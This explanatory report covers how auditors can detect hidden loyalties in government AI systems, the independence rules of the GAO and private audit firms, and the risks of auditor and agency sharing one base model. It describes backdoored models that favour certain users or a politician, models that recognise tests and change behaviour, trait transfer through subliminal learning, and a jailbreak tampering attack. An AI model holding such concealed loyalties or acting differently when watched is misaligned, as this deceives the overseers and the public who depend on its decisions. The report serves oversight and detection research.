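The three best tools all queried the model being tested, using a second model to write many varied prompts. They also needed access that a chat window does not offer, such as the ability to have the model continue raw text. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped in some cases but did worse overall. In one group of models, for example, the investigator found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with a tool that read internal activity, and in 15 with a query tool.

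Another of the behaviours, which resembles what FAI fears, was favouritism: the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed this, and none of the tools that look inside the model helped. But when a query tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this clue and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

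These results do not quite contradict the 2025 experiment, because the AI investigator never saw the training data, which may have helped the human teams more than the weights did. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who could only query a model missed its loyalty to a politician when they did not know whom it favoured, and usually missed it even when they did. A check of the training data found the loyalty.

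An evaluator who worries that a model is loyal to someone in the executive has only a few people to test for. The evaluator could write 400 pairs of complaints about misspent public money, identical except that one complaint in each pair concerns the current head of a department and the other concerns a predecessor. The model is asked whether to refer each complaint for investigation. If it treats the two complaints differently in 50 pairs, a model with no preference should be easier on the current head in about 25 of them. A result of 43 would very rarely happen by chance. It would not prove that anyone planted a loyalty, because the model's training data may contain more praise of that person, but an auditor would want to know in either case. The test would still miss a loyalty that operates only in situations the evaluator did not think to include.

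Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. On the hardest quarter of the 56 models, the investigator succeeded in only 22 percent of runs on average, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which of the models most resembles one a real company might supply. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have surpassed, so a stronger investigator might do better.

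The models under test are improving too. According to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report for which Britain's AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts, existing oversight methods largely work on today's systems but depend on features that future systems may lack. Leading models can increasingly tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. A model with a hidden loyalty might pass every test if it could tell an evaluator's complaints from real ones.

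### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even a thorough search of the training data could miss something. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one model that it loved cats and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers alone, and it sometimes picked up the fondness for cats. A person reading the lists would have found nothing about animals. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the effect works only if both models come from the same base model.

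This matters if an auditor adapts its model from the agency's. Suppose the firm behind AuditLens, the invented audit tool, trains the base model that AuditLens and ClaimSort share on thousands of ClaimSort's old decisions. If ClaimSort has a hidden loyalty to one employer, AuditLens might acquire that loyalty, even if the firm first removes every case involving the employer.

The risk is probably small. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that in open-weight models the effect depends on LoRA, a kind of training that saves compute by leaving the original weights alone and adding a small set of new ones. The effect disappeared when the researchers retrained the whole model, and largely disappeared when they changed the model's standing instructions. In one test, a model was trained on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves. It then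 mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers about favourite animals when it had the same instructions as in training, and in 13 percent when it had none. Before the training, the figure was 9 percent. The researchers saw no effect in a Llama model.

That is not quite enough to dismiss the problem. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several OpenAI models, and OpenAI does not disclose how it does this kind of training for customers. A small audit firm would also probably choose the cheap method. The simplest precaution is to avoid training an audit tool on the output of the system it will check.

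A shared base model is a more serious problem than shared training data. If the loyalty is in the base model, ClaimSort and AuditLens both have it from the start, and nothing needs to pass between them. Building AuditLens on a different base would address both problems if that base does not have the same loyalty. A loyalty might also pass to later models, because companies train new models partly on text that older ones wrote. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which model produced each piece of this text, and an evaluator could ask to see the record.

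### Objections to a congressional evaluator

Sceptics can point out that FAI has no example of a hidden loyalty in a government system. Banerjee and Aarne do describe a real attack, but its aim was to let users get round a model's safety rules. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator carried it out in 2025 by tampering with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Banerjee and Aarne also judged that the models of the time could not yet scheme for someone across many different situations, which they call a sophisticated secret loyalty. Their list of likely attackers includes foreign states, company insiders and terrorists, but not the US executive, and they address their recommendations to executive agencies.

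FAI's supporters could reply that a modest search costs little. Researchers can run paired tests on public models without a new law, and the AuditBench models show that narrow favouritism is already technically possible. Congress could fund more tests if the early ones found something. Supporters could also say, correctly, that few people have searched with the access they would need, but that argument is weaker because it would justify looking for almost anything.

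Congress might also misuse its own evaluator. FAI warns that anyone with the access needed to test a model can also use that access to shape it. This applies to a committee chair as much as to a White House aide. FAI's proposed standard, loyalty to the law and the Constitution, is open to dispute because the parties disagree about what the Constitution requires. Banerjee and Aarne support independent oversight but caution that official assessments of ideological bias easily become political. A congressional majority could treat any unwelcome answer from a model as a sign of loyalty to its opponents.

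Congress has somewhat less power over an individual company, since it does not sign the contracts or issue the export licences, but it can still pass laws and hold hearings. A better safeguard would be for the evaluator to test only whether a model treats the same facts differently depending on who benefits, including when members of Congress benefit. The evaluator would then not need to decide which policies a model should prefer. If it published its methods after each round, the executive's testers and outside researchers could repeat the tests and dispute the results.

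The hardest practical problem is access. Companies guard their weights and training data, and even the center tests models by agreement with them. FAI thinks some companies would welcome an evaluator, because they could tell an official who wanted a secret loyalty built into a model that the evaluator would catch it. They could not honestly promise that now, because the best tool in AuditBench failed in 42 percent of runs. A company whose sales depend on the executive branch may also hesitate to help Congress examine its model.

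Some forms of access would be easier to agree on than others. A company could allow the raw-text queries that worked best in AuditBench without handing over its weights. It could also run the evaluator's searches on its own training data and share only the matches, though the evaluator would have to trust the company to search everything. Developers already give the center versions of their models with reduced safeguards, so they would find it awkward to argue that a government tester should have no more access than a customer.

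If testing remains unreliable, offices can still limit the damage. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the government buy from several developers and have employees use different companies' models to check each other's work. That should help against a foreign agent who has infiltrated one company, but less against the executive, which has leverage over all the companies.

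## The US congressional auditor and its independence rules

FAI would accept putting its tester of government AI in GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO's standards for auditors of federal, state and local programmes, known as the Yellow Book, define in some detail what makes an auditor independent. They concern people and organisations rather than software, so it takes some interpretation to apply them to an auditor whose AI tool runs on the same base model as the agency's.

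### What the Yellow Book requires

The current edition, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), applies to performance audits (audits of how well a programme works) that began on or after 15 December 2025. Its definition of independence and list of threats match those in GAO's *Independence*, a chapter of the previous (2018) edition, so they predate the chatbots that auditors now use.

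GAO divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind, which international standards call independence in fact, is a state of mind that lets an auditor work without influences that compromise professional judgment. Even an honest auditor can lack independence in appearance, which is the absence of circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or professional scepticism had been compromised.

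Auditors "must" be independent of the agency they audit, and GAO uses "must" only for requirements without exceptions. They "should" look for threats to their independence, judge how serious each one is, apply safeguards and record what they did. They may depart from a "should" requirement only in rare circumstances, and they then have to achieve the same purpose by other means and document their reasons. If no safeguard reduces a threat to an acceptable level, they normally have to decline the audit or stop it. If, after publishing a report, they discover a threat that would have changed it, they have to tell the recipients and take the report off their website.

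GAO's examples of safeguards include consulting an independent third party, removing an auditor who has a conflict, having an uninvolved auditor review the work, and asking another audit organisation to redo part of it. Small offices can find these safeguards difficult to apply. In March 2024 the two internal auditors of Deschutes County, Oregon, told their audit committee that they had not used uninvolved reviewers because both worked on every audit (Deschutes County, 2024). An office like that might be tempted to use a chatbot as the reviewer, but a chatbot that had helped with the audit would not be uninvolved.

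### The seven threats applied to a shared vendor

Suppose the labour department refuses claims using ClaimSort, its auditor rereads them using AuditLens, and both products run on the same base model. The Yellow Book requires the auditor to be independent of the audited entity, which here is the department. It does not generally require independence from the department's suppliers, so sharing a supplier does not by itself break the rule. However, an auditor examining whether the vendor delivered what the department paid for must also be independent of the vendor, as in GAO's example of auditors who check contractors' compliance with their contracts.

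The auditor still has to consider seven kinds of threat. The table's middle column summarises GAO's text, and the last column is interpretation.

| Threat | What the standard covers | Does a shared vendor create it? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest that improperly influences the auditor | Possibly, if criticism of the vendor could cost the auditor its tools |
| Self-review | An auditor judging the results of its own earlier nonaudit services | Only if the auditor helped build or set up ClaimSort |
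| Bias | An auditor's political, ideological, social or other convictions | No, because the convictions have to be the auditor's |
| Familiarity | A close or long relationship with the agency's managers or staff | No |
| Undue influence | Outside pressure that affects the auditor's ability to judge objectively | Possibly, if the agency or the White House can change or withdraw AuditLens |
| Management participation | An auditor doing the job of the agency's management | Only if the auditor helps run ClaimSort |
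| Structural | The audit body's place within government | No, though an agency that hosts its auditor's system may add to an existing threat |

Undue influence fits best. GAO's examples include outside interference with the "selection or application of engagement procedures" and restrictions on money "or other resources" that hinder auditors' work. An executive order that took away an inspector general's AI tool halfway through an audit would come close to matching both examples. A routine change to the tool's settings by the department's IT staff is a less clear case, because it might alter the procedure without pressuring the auditor. The rule seems better suited to deliberate interference than to accidents.

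GAO's bias rule addresses a problem similar to hidden loyalties in AI models. One of its examples is an audit team member whose "loyalty to" a group, entity or level of government could affect their objectivity. A model with a concealed loyalty to a department head could compromise an audit in the same way. But GAO defines the team as auditors and an auditor as an individual, so the rule does not apply to a biased model, even one doing an employee's task.

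The appearance test has a similar limit. An informed outsider who learned that AuditLens and ClaimSort misread the same payslips would have good reason to doubt the audit's result, but not necessarily the auditor's integrity or objectivity. A complaint about professional scepticism would be stronger. GAO's hypothetical outsider considers what the auditor knows or could reasonably be expected to know. An auditor who knows that the two products share a model and accepts their agreement without testing it is arguably not sceptical enough. The complaint would be weaker if both vendors had refused to tell the auditor about the shared model.

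### Whether the vendor counts as a specialist

Auditors often need help from outside specialists, such as an engineer when they audit a bridge programme. GAO defines a specialist as "an individual or organization" that assists auditors with an audit and has skill in a field other than accounting or auditing. The audit team has to check that the specialist is competent and assess the specialist's independence by looking for the same threats as it would with an auditor.

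If the vendor of the base model were a specialist, the self-review threat would be obvious. GAO's first example of that threat is an organisation that reports on how well a system works after designing or implementing it. The vendor made the model inside ClaimSort and would be helping to judge ClaimSort's decisions.

However, GAO has another category that fits a software company better. A "service provider" is an outside individual or organisation that supplies a human, technological or intellectual resource for audits. The resource must be "appropriate for use", but the rule on service providers does not mention the provider's independence. There is also a practical reason to treat software companies as service providers. If every company whose software helped with an audit were a specialist, auditors would have to assess Microsoft's independence before using its spreadsheet software.

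The independence rules should apply to the vendor's engineers who write the prompts for a particular audit, adapt the model to its files or explain the results, because they are assisting the auditors. GAO treats people with expertise in information technology as auditors rather than specialists when that expertise falls within the field of auditing, but these engineers would have to meet the independence rules in either role.

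The rules oddly treat hiring people differently from licensing their product. If the auditor paid ClaimSort's designers to reread 1,000 refusals, the Yellow Book would require it to address an evident self-review threat. If the auditor instead licensed a model from the same company to reread them, it would explicitly have to consider only whether the model was appropriate for use. As software takes over the reading that junior auditors used to do, more of an audit falls under the rules for software instead of the rules for people.

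The word "appropriate" could still rule out a tool that tends to repeat ClaimSort's errors, since such a tool is poorly suited to finding them, however well it does on other tasks. The 2024 edition also requires audit organisations to assess and respond to risks to the quality of their work, and the first evaluation of their new quality management system is due by 15 December 2026. CIGIE's *Toolkit for Implementing Quality Risk Assessments* (2025), from the council of federal inspectors general, helps their offices with this process, and GAO's *Establishing and Maintaining a System of Quality Management* (2025) gives further guidance. An office could list a shared base model as a quality risk and respond with a test that uses planted errors. This would be sensible, but it is an interpretation of the rules.

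GAO asks its analysts and auditors to attest to their independence every two weeks, according to its *Updating Government Auditing Standards*. Someone enrolled in a federal loan programme, for instance, should not audit that programme. GAO could adapt this routine by using a similar form for each audit to record the models that the team used and those inside the agency's systems, so that somebody at least notices an overlap.

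### What the evidence rules add

The Yellow Book's evidence rules depend less on whether a person or a machine did the reading. Auditors must have enough evidence, of good enough quality, to support their findings and conclusions. Quality consists of relevance, validity (whether the evidence represents what it is supposed to represent) and reliability. GAO warns that a large volume of evidence does not make up for a lack of any of these, which matters when a tool can produce 1,000 assessments overnight.

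Auditors also have to assess "computer-processed information", including information they extracted themselves. AuditLens's output seems to fit this category. If nobody has assessed the reliability of a piece of evidence, GAO counts that as a limitation. When that evidence is significant to the findings, the auditors should do more work, such as seeking corroboration from independent sources. GAO generally considers original documents more reliable than copies, and direct examination more reliable than indirect evidence.

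In the earlier example, ClaimSort got 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong and AuditLens missed 30 of them. An auditor who opened only the files that AuditLens flagged would find 20 errors and might report an error rate of 2 percent instead of the true 5 percent. The two systems' agreement on the other files is not independent corroboration if both misread the same payslips. In its guidance, GAO prefers statistical sampling when auditors need a representative sample, which supports checking a random selection of the unflagged files against the original payslips.

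The evidence rules therefore cover much of what the independence rules miss. The evidence rules are weakest before evidence collection starts. If an office uses AI to decide which agencies or files to examine, those the model does not select may never become evidence in any audit. A report on the selected cases could then meet every evidence rule and still miss the worst problem.

Auditors also have to document their work so that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit can understand what they did and what evidence they obtained. For an AI tool, that should mean keeping the prompts, the outputs, and the name and version of the model. The standard does not explicitly require these records, but without them a reviewer cannot tell whether two systems used the same model at the time of the audit. Even with them, the reviewer may be unable to repeat the work if the vendor has withdrawn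 that version.

### International standards and guidance on AI

The International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI) sets standards for national audit offices, which American auditors may use together with the Yellow Book in performance audits. INTOSAI's code of ethics divides independence into the same two parts as the Yellow Book and has nearly the same appearance test. The broader principles in its Mexico Declaration of 2007 are more useful on the question of tools. The declaration calls for national auditors to have unrestricted access to information and adequate human, material and monetary resources, and says the executive should not control or direct their access to those resources.

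If AI models count as material resources, this principle covers more than GAO's seven threats. An audit office that can get its model only through a price list run by the executive, or on terms that let the executive suspend it, would have an independence problem even if nobody had tried to influence an audit. However, the declaration predates these tools, and no court can enforce its principles. It also covers national audit offices such as GAO, not inspectors general inside departments.

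GAO's guidance on AI began with the accountability framework it published in June 2021. The framework covers governance, data, performance and monitoring, and each part includes questions for an agency and procedures for its auditors. Under data, for example, an auditor asks where the data used to build a model came from and whether it is reliable. Under monitoring, the auditor asks whether the agency checks that the system still works as intended after conditions change. GAO wrote the framework mainly for examining other organisations' AI, but an audit office could ask the vendor of its own tool the same questions.

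GAO, Congress's auditor, might not get answers from AI developers. It met with commercial developers for *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report on how companies build generative AI. According to an excerpt on OrangeSlices AI, the developers did not give GAO detailed information about their training data beyond what their public documents already contained.

### GAO's own AI

GAO listed ten AI uses as of March 2026. Five were in operation:

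- searching audits of organisations that receive federal grants, summarising their findings and predicting areas of risk
- sorting large collections of text, such as public comments on proposed regulations, by theme
- extracting information from documents into tables
- finding laws that require GAO to carry out an audit
- summarising written answers in GAO's staff survey.

The others were still prototypes or ideas. One was a late-stage prototype of a generative AI tool that would give GAO staff a single place to get the data they need for audit findings. GAO was also trying out ways to match its reports to the interests of members of Congress and to measure the benefits of its recommendations.

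Most of these uses would do little harm if the model missed something. If the software overlooked a law requiring an audit, the committee that wrote the law would presumably ask where the audit was. The tool for grant audits needs more care, because its predictions could influence where auditors look. The staff tool could matter most in the long run, since it may become the usual way to search the evidence.

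The staff tool probably grew out of Galileo, a language model that GAO's Innovation Lab began testing some years ago. Taka Ariga, then the lab's director, told FedScoop that GAO wanted to use such a model in its own work and to learn how generative AI operates, so that it could better oversee agencies' use of it. The second aim is a good reason for auditors to use AI, because an auditor who has seen a model leave an important fact out of a summary will know to look for the same fault at an agency.

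It is unclear which company made the base model. GAO lists no vendor for any of the ten uses. EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the website of a European network of technology-assessment offices, compares the model's capabilities to those found in industry and mentions added GAO information and security. GAO does use commercial software elsewhere. MeriTalk's *GAO to Complete Cloud Transition by December, Expand Galileo LLM* (2025) reported that GAO planned to move fully to the cloud by the end of that year and was consolidating dozens of custom-built applications onto three core systems, which include Microsoft Power Platform and ServiceNow.

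Microsoft also supplies agencies that GAO audits. Some officials at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, have an AI feature in Microsoft Teams that summarises meetings, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This does not show that GAO and the IRS rely on the same model, because Microsoft sells many products and not all use a language model.

The government's AI inventories are unlikely to show whether an agency and its auditor use the same AI products. The IRS listed 126 active uses in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, but GAO found that the list omitted several tools that, according to IRS officials, the agency had under contract to help build criminal cases. The IRS did not list one system for spotting possible insider threats until more than two and a half years after work on it began. Agencies may also leave some common commercial products out of their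 public lists, and those are the products most likely to be in use at both an agency and its auditor. The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, which included better quality checks on the inventory and clearer reporting instructions for staff.

The AI strategy that GAO (2026) published in August lists collaboration with other legislative agencies to reduce duplicated effort as a strength. That makes sense for their budgets, but if the agencies all settle on one model, Congress will lose the chance for one office's system to catch what another office's system missed.

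GAO also requires any AI-generated content that informs an audit to be "human-reviewed before use and grounded in verifiable source material". Reviewers should catch most invented facts, because they can look for each claim in the source. The rule helps less with omissions, which is also true of the Veterans Affairs inspectors' check of their summaries.

### Agencies that withheld their records

Better tools do little to help auditors who cannot get the records. GAO faced this problem when it examined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), whose cost-cutting teams the Trump administration had placed inside federal agencies. Over 18 months, GAO tried to find out which information systems the teams could access at six agencies and whether the agencies had protected the data. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that GAO published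 the results on 29 September 2026.

GAO found that the teams had access to more than 23 systems at four agencies, but could not determine the extent of that access. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not respond to its requests. The consumer finance bureau, the securities regulator and the Education Department answered some questions and refused others, citing lawsuits or the nature of the information. The consumer finance bureau complained that GAO's requests showed a "fundamental lack of understanding" of how the executive branch manages its staff. GAO replied that it had routinely obtained this kind of information in earlier cybersecurity audits and had kept it confidential.

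The weather and oceans agency, NOAA, went further and questioned GAO's authority to do the audit. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that two agencies had challenged that authority. NOAA's general counsel argued that GAO could not audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, its senior member from the minority party. The argument looks weak because federal law lets GAO start an evaluation on its own initiative, and requires one when either house of Congress orders it or a committee with jurisdiction asks.

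GAO can assess an agency's security controls in detail when it has the evidence, as it did in a review at the Treasury's payments bureau. It rated each of 14 controls on DOGE employees' access to the bureau's systems and found that the bureau had fully implemented only five. Congress learned from the review which controls were missing, but it could not learn this about the six agencies in the September report.

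GAO also asked 25 agencies about DOGE personnel for an earlier report on ethics and records training. According to MeriTalk, nine agencies supplied records, six had nobody who met GAO's criteria, and ten sent nothing or sent records too late. GAO reported that the nine agencies' records covered 64 people, of whom 49 had completed ethics training and 18 had completed records training. The Executive Office of the President did not respond to GAO's requests for its training records and financial disclosures.

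An AI tool could make such a gap harder to see. Suppose the labour department gives its auditor 700 of the 1,000 refusals and holds back the 300 that lawyers are disputing. AuditLens could summarise the 700 fluently and accurately, but the summary would omit the cases most likely to be wrong. The Yellow Book's rule for this situation does not get auditors the missing records. It warns readers, because the auditors may have to qualify their statement of compliance with the standards and explain how the restriction affected the audit.

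### GAO's legal powers

GAO has a statutory right to agencies' records and can sue to enforce it. The comptroller general, who heads GAO, first makes a written request and gives the agency 20 days to respond. If the agency doesn't provide the records, the comptroller general reports the refusal to the president and Congress, among others, and can sue after another 20 days. The president or the White House budget director can block a suit over certain records by certifying that their release would substantially impair the government's operations. The Daily Herald reported that the current budget director, Russell Vought, has questioned whether GAO should exist.

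GAO rarely sues. In its best-known lawsuit, it sought records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2002 because the comptroller general lacked standing. Congress passed a law in 2017 confirming that GAO can sue for agency records.

These powers do not cover most of what an AI vendor holds. GAO can subpoena a private company's records only if a law or an agreement already gives it access to them. An agency can hand over its contract, its prompts and its log of ClaimSort's decisions, but it usually does not have the model's weights or training data. If Congress wants GAO to examine those, it must pass a law that gives GAO access or require agencies to write access into their contracts.

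GAO also cannot order an agency to stop using a system. In *Bowsher v. Synar*, a 1986 case about automatic budget cuts, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give executive power to the comptroller general, because Congress can remove that official. This removal arrangement protects GAO from the president, but it also limits GAO to reports and recommendations.

GAO also needs competent offices inside the agencies, since it cannot inspect records that nobody made. In October 2026 it reported on the Pentagon office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. If so few people are testing systems and documenting the results, an outside auditor will probably have fewer records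 to inspect.

### The next head of GAO

GAO is structurally independent of the agencies it audits under the Yellow Book's criteria. It belongs to a different branch, and the Senate must confirm its head, the comptroller general, whom the president cannot remove. When Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, Orice Williams Brown, GAO's chief operating officer, became acting comptroller general. By law, a comptroller general designates a GAO employee to fill such a vacancy, so the president could not install an acting head from outside.

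Eric Ueland, the president's pick for the permanent appointment, comes from a senior post at the White House budget office, which writes the rules on agencies' use and purchase of AI and collects their AI inventories. GAO's examples of threats to independence include an audit-team member who was recently a "senior manager of the audited entity" and one who recently worked there with significant influence over the subject of the audit. Both examples would seem to apply if Ueland took part in an audit of the government's AI policy soon after confirmation.

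The safeguard in GAO's rules for that case is to take the person off the audit and have others direct and sign it. This would be harder to do with the head of GAO, who also influences budgets, promotions and the choice of audits. And if GAO never starts an audit, outside reviewers have no report to question.

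## Independence rules for hired auditors of companies and algorithms

Congress pays for GAO's audits, but a listed company pays its own auditor. American law has required such audits since the 1930s, and lawmakers have since extended the idea of a hired, independent examiner to recruitment software, online platforms and some AI systems. Because the client pays, a hired auditor has a reason to be lenient that a government auditor mostly lacks, so the independence rules deal mainly with fees, jobs and shareholdings. They rarely address an auditor whose AI tool runs on the same model as the system under audit.

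### Enron and its auditor

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed at the end of 2001. It also sold Enron consulting and extensive internal auditing, a combination Enron called "an integrated audit". In *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a U.S. Senate subcommittee reported that Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, with about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. Consulting fees had first exceeded audit fees in 1999.

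Andersen's auditors had to judge some of the deals that the firm had advised on. Enron had set up companies known as the Raptors, supposedly to protect itself against losses on its investments. Real protection would have passed the risk to someone else, but the Raptors held only Enron shares and contracts for more of them, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. Andersen advised on the Raptors at every stage and charged about $1.3 million for the work, according to an investigation for Enron's board that the subcommittee cites. In 2001 Andersen concluded that the accounting method it had recommended for the Raptors broke the rules, and Enron had to cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion.

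Andersen's accountants had repeatedly raised concerns about the Raptors, but Enron's directors told the subcommittee that nobody had passed these on to the board. In March 2001, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the Enron work. The check failed because people who had seen a fault had reasons to give way. When two AI systems misread the same payslip, the failure comes earlier. Removing the fees would not help, because nobody has seen a fault that they could report or suppress.

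Enron's audit committee formally reviewed Andersen's independence every year, relying on what the firm told it. At a hearing, Senator Susan Collins asked the committee's former chairman, Robert Jaedicke, whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management. He said he had not, and that such auditors "would not last very long if they did that".

It is hard to tell how much harm the consulting fees alone did, because the audit fee of $25 million a year already gave Enron's auditor a good reason to keep the company happy. Separating consulting from auditing stops a firm from judging its own advice, but the client still pays for the audit.

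### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred

The U.S. Congress responded in *Public Law 107-204* (2002), better known as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, by listing services that an accounting firm may not sell to a listed company while auditing it. They are:

- bookkeeping
- designing or implementing financial information systems
- appraisals and valuations
- actuarial work
- internal auditing
- management functions and human resources
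- broking and investment banking
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit
- anything else that a new oversight board, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, adds by regulation.

The firm can still sell other services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance. The committee, rather than the company's managers, hires the auditor and sets its pay, and committee members may not take consulting fees from the company. The partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it must both step aside after five years in a row. A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for the firm within the previous year.

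Congress required listed companies to fund the oversight board and its inspectors through a fee proportional to each company's market value, so the board doesn't have to please any one company to keep its funding.

The ban on designing financial systems comes closest to covering AI. An accounting firm that built a company's invoice-sorting software could not also audit that company. However, the ban applies only to what the audit firm supplies, so the Act allows a company and its auditor to license the same model from a third business.

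Partner rotation has a similar limit. The new partner has no friendships to protect or past decisions to defend, but the company keeps the same audit firm, with the same methods and software. A new partner who uses the old partner's AI tool will get the same summaries. Congress asked GAO to study whether companies should also have to change firms, but the Act did not require them to.

### Four firms to choose from

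Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal. The Justice Department indicted it for obstruction of justice in 2002, and its staff and clients left. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Andersen's collapse left four large firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, down from eight in the 1980s. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) found that the four audited more than 78 percent of American public companies, and that those clients made 99 percent of all public companies' sales.

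Independence rules narrow this choice further. Suppose Deloitte audits a multinational, EY runs the company's internal audit and KPMG is installing its accounting system. If the company wants to replace Deloitte, only PwC can take over, unless the company first ends one of the other contracts. If PwC has no specialists in the company's industry, there may be no suitable replacement. In an extreme case from GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008), one of the four firms had 77 percent of the 2006 audit market in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting, and another had 1 percent.

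For that report, GAO surveyed almost 600 companies, 73 percent of which replied. Among the large ones, 82 percent thought they had three or fewer firms to choose from, but a company that leaves one of four firms has only three left anyway. Stronger evidence of limited choice is that 57 percent of large companies called the number inadequate and that 96 percent bought some non-audit services from one of the four, though not all of those services would have disqualified the firm. The independence rules seem to have determined the choice of auditor for relatively few companies. Of the large ones that had kept their auditor since 2003, 27 percent gave the rules at least some importance in that decision, and 9 percent gave them great or very great importance. A few companies kept at least one of the four free of prohibited work so that they could hire it as their auditor later.

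Economists measure market concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. Four equal firms would score 4 × 25² = 2,500. GAO calculated a score of 2,300 for audits of American companies in 2006, when antitrust regulators regarded anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In the utilities sector, the score was over 3,500.

In theory, so few sellers could charge too much or get careless. For companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the median fee as a share of assets did almost triple between 2000 and 2006. But GAO's statistical model indicated that other factors explained the rise, and many of the people it asked pointed to the extra work that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required. Companies generally thought audit quality had improved. GAO recommended no action, though it warned that the loss of another large firm could be more serious. These findings are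 only partly reassuring. GAO showed that large companies had fewer auditors to choose from, but its evidence on quality was largely the opinion of clients, and its earlier report had found no research that connected consolidation with audit quality or auditor independence.

The largest companies still have little choice of auditor. The four firms audit about 90 percent of the top category of American listed companies, according to *Who Audits Public Companies?* (2026). The British regulator, the FRC (2025), reported that smaller firms raised their share of the audits of "public interest entities", such as listed companies, banks and insurers, from 22 percent at the start of the decade to 40 percent in 2024. They gained mostly smaller clients. The four firms still collect 98 percent of the audit fees from the 350 largest listed companies, according to AB magazine's *Fingers in pies*, and all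 29 of those companies that changed auditor in 2024 moved from one of the four to another.

A company that looks outside the Big Four may get a worse audit. American inspectors found that 8 percent of the Big Four audits they examined in 2025 lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. At the next two firms they inspected, BDO and Grant Thornton, the rates were 34 and 33 percent, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. The inspectors choose mainly risky audits, so these are not error rates for audits in general, and the Big Four's rate had been 26 percent two years earlier. Still, the client faces much the same choice as an audit office deciding between an accurate AI model related to the agency's and a weaker, unrelated one.

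The shortage has created pressure to relax the rules. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl dispels rumors of weakening auditor independence rules* reports that Kurt Hohl, chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), recalled meeting a company chairman and an audit committee member who said that independence restrictions left them no choice of auditor. In May 2026, Hohl suggested that the oversight board could revise or drop its own two-decade-old independence rules, which conflict with newer ones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). The SEC may then revisit its own rules, but Center for Audit Quality's *AIA conversation with SEC leaders* reports that a proposal would come the following year at the earliest.

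### Technology that an audit firm sells to its client

Accounting firms now sell software as well as advice. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which writes an ethics code for the profession worldwide, covers software sales in its *Technology-related Revisions to the Code*. If a firm sells or licenses technology to a company it audits, the code's restrictions on non-audit services can apply, just as they would if the firm's staff had done the work. For listed companies and other public interest entities, the code forbids any such service that might lead the firm to review its own work.

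The same provision covers indirect sales. Suppose an accounting firm licenses invoice-sorting software to a bookkeeping bureau, and one of the firm's audit clients sends its invoices to the bureau. The firm has sold the client nothing, but its software helps produce the accounts the firm will audit. Under the code, the firm is to consider the rules on services in this case too. Few other independence rules cover software that reaches a client through an intermediary.

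Under the code, software can also create a self-review threat, for example when it draws on the accountant's or the firm's own expertise. If a firm's accountants decided how a program should classify leases, an auditor from the firm who checks the program's output is checking colleagues' judgment. A shared base model raises a similar worry, but the code's example covers the audit firm's own judgment, so it does not fit a model that an unrelated company made and licensed to both sides.

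The rules are less strict when the audit firm buys from the client. Licensing a client's technology in the normal course of business, at a market price, does not usually create an independence problem. The code suggests reducing or ending a purchase if its "nature and magnitude" might give the auditor an interest in the client's goodwill. This could plausibly apply to a firm that ran every audit on one company's AI model and then had to audit that company. Licensing in either direction might also amount to a close business relationship, depending on the facts.

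The code also requires accountants to decide whether a technology's output is appropriate for the purpose before they rely on it. Accountants could use this requirement, like the Yellow Book's similar test for outside resources, to reject a tool that repeats the client's errors. The factors the code lists include whether somebody has tested the tool for that purpose, how far the accountant will rely on it, and whether the accountant can explain it, but not whether the client uses the same technology.

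### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion to hire an independent auditor to test it for bias every year. They must also publish the results and tell candidates about the software, or face civil penalties (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

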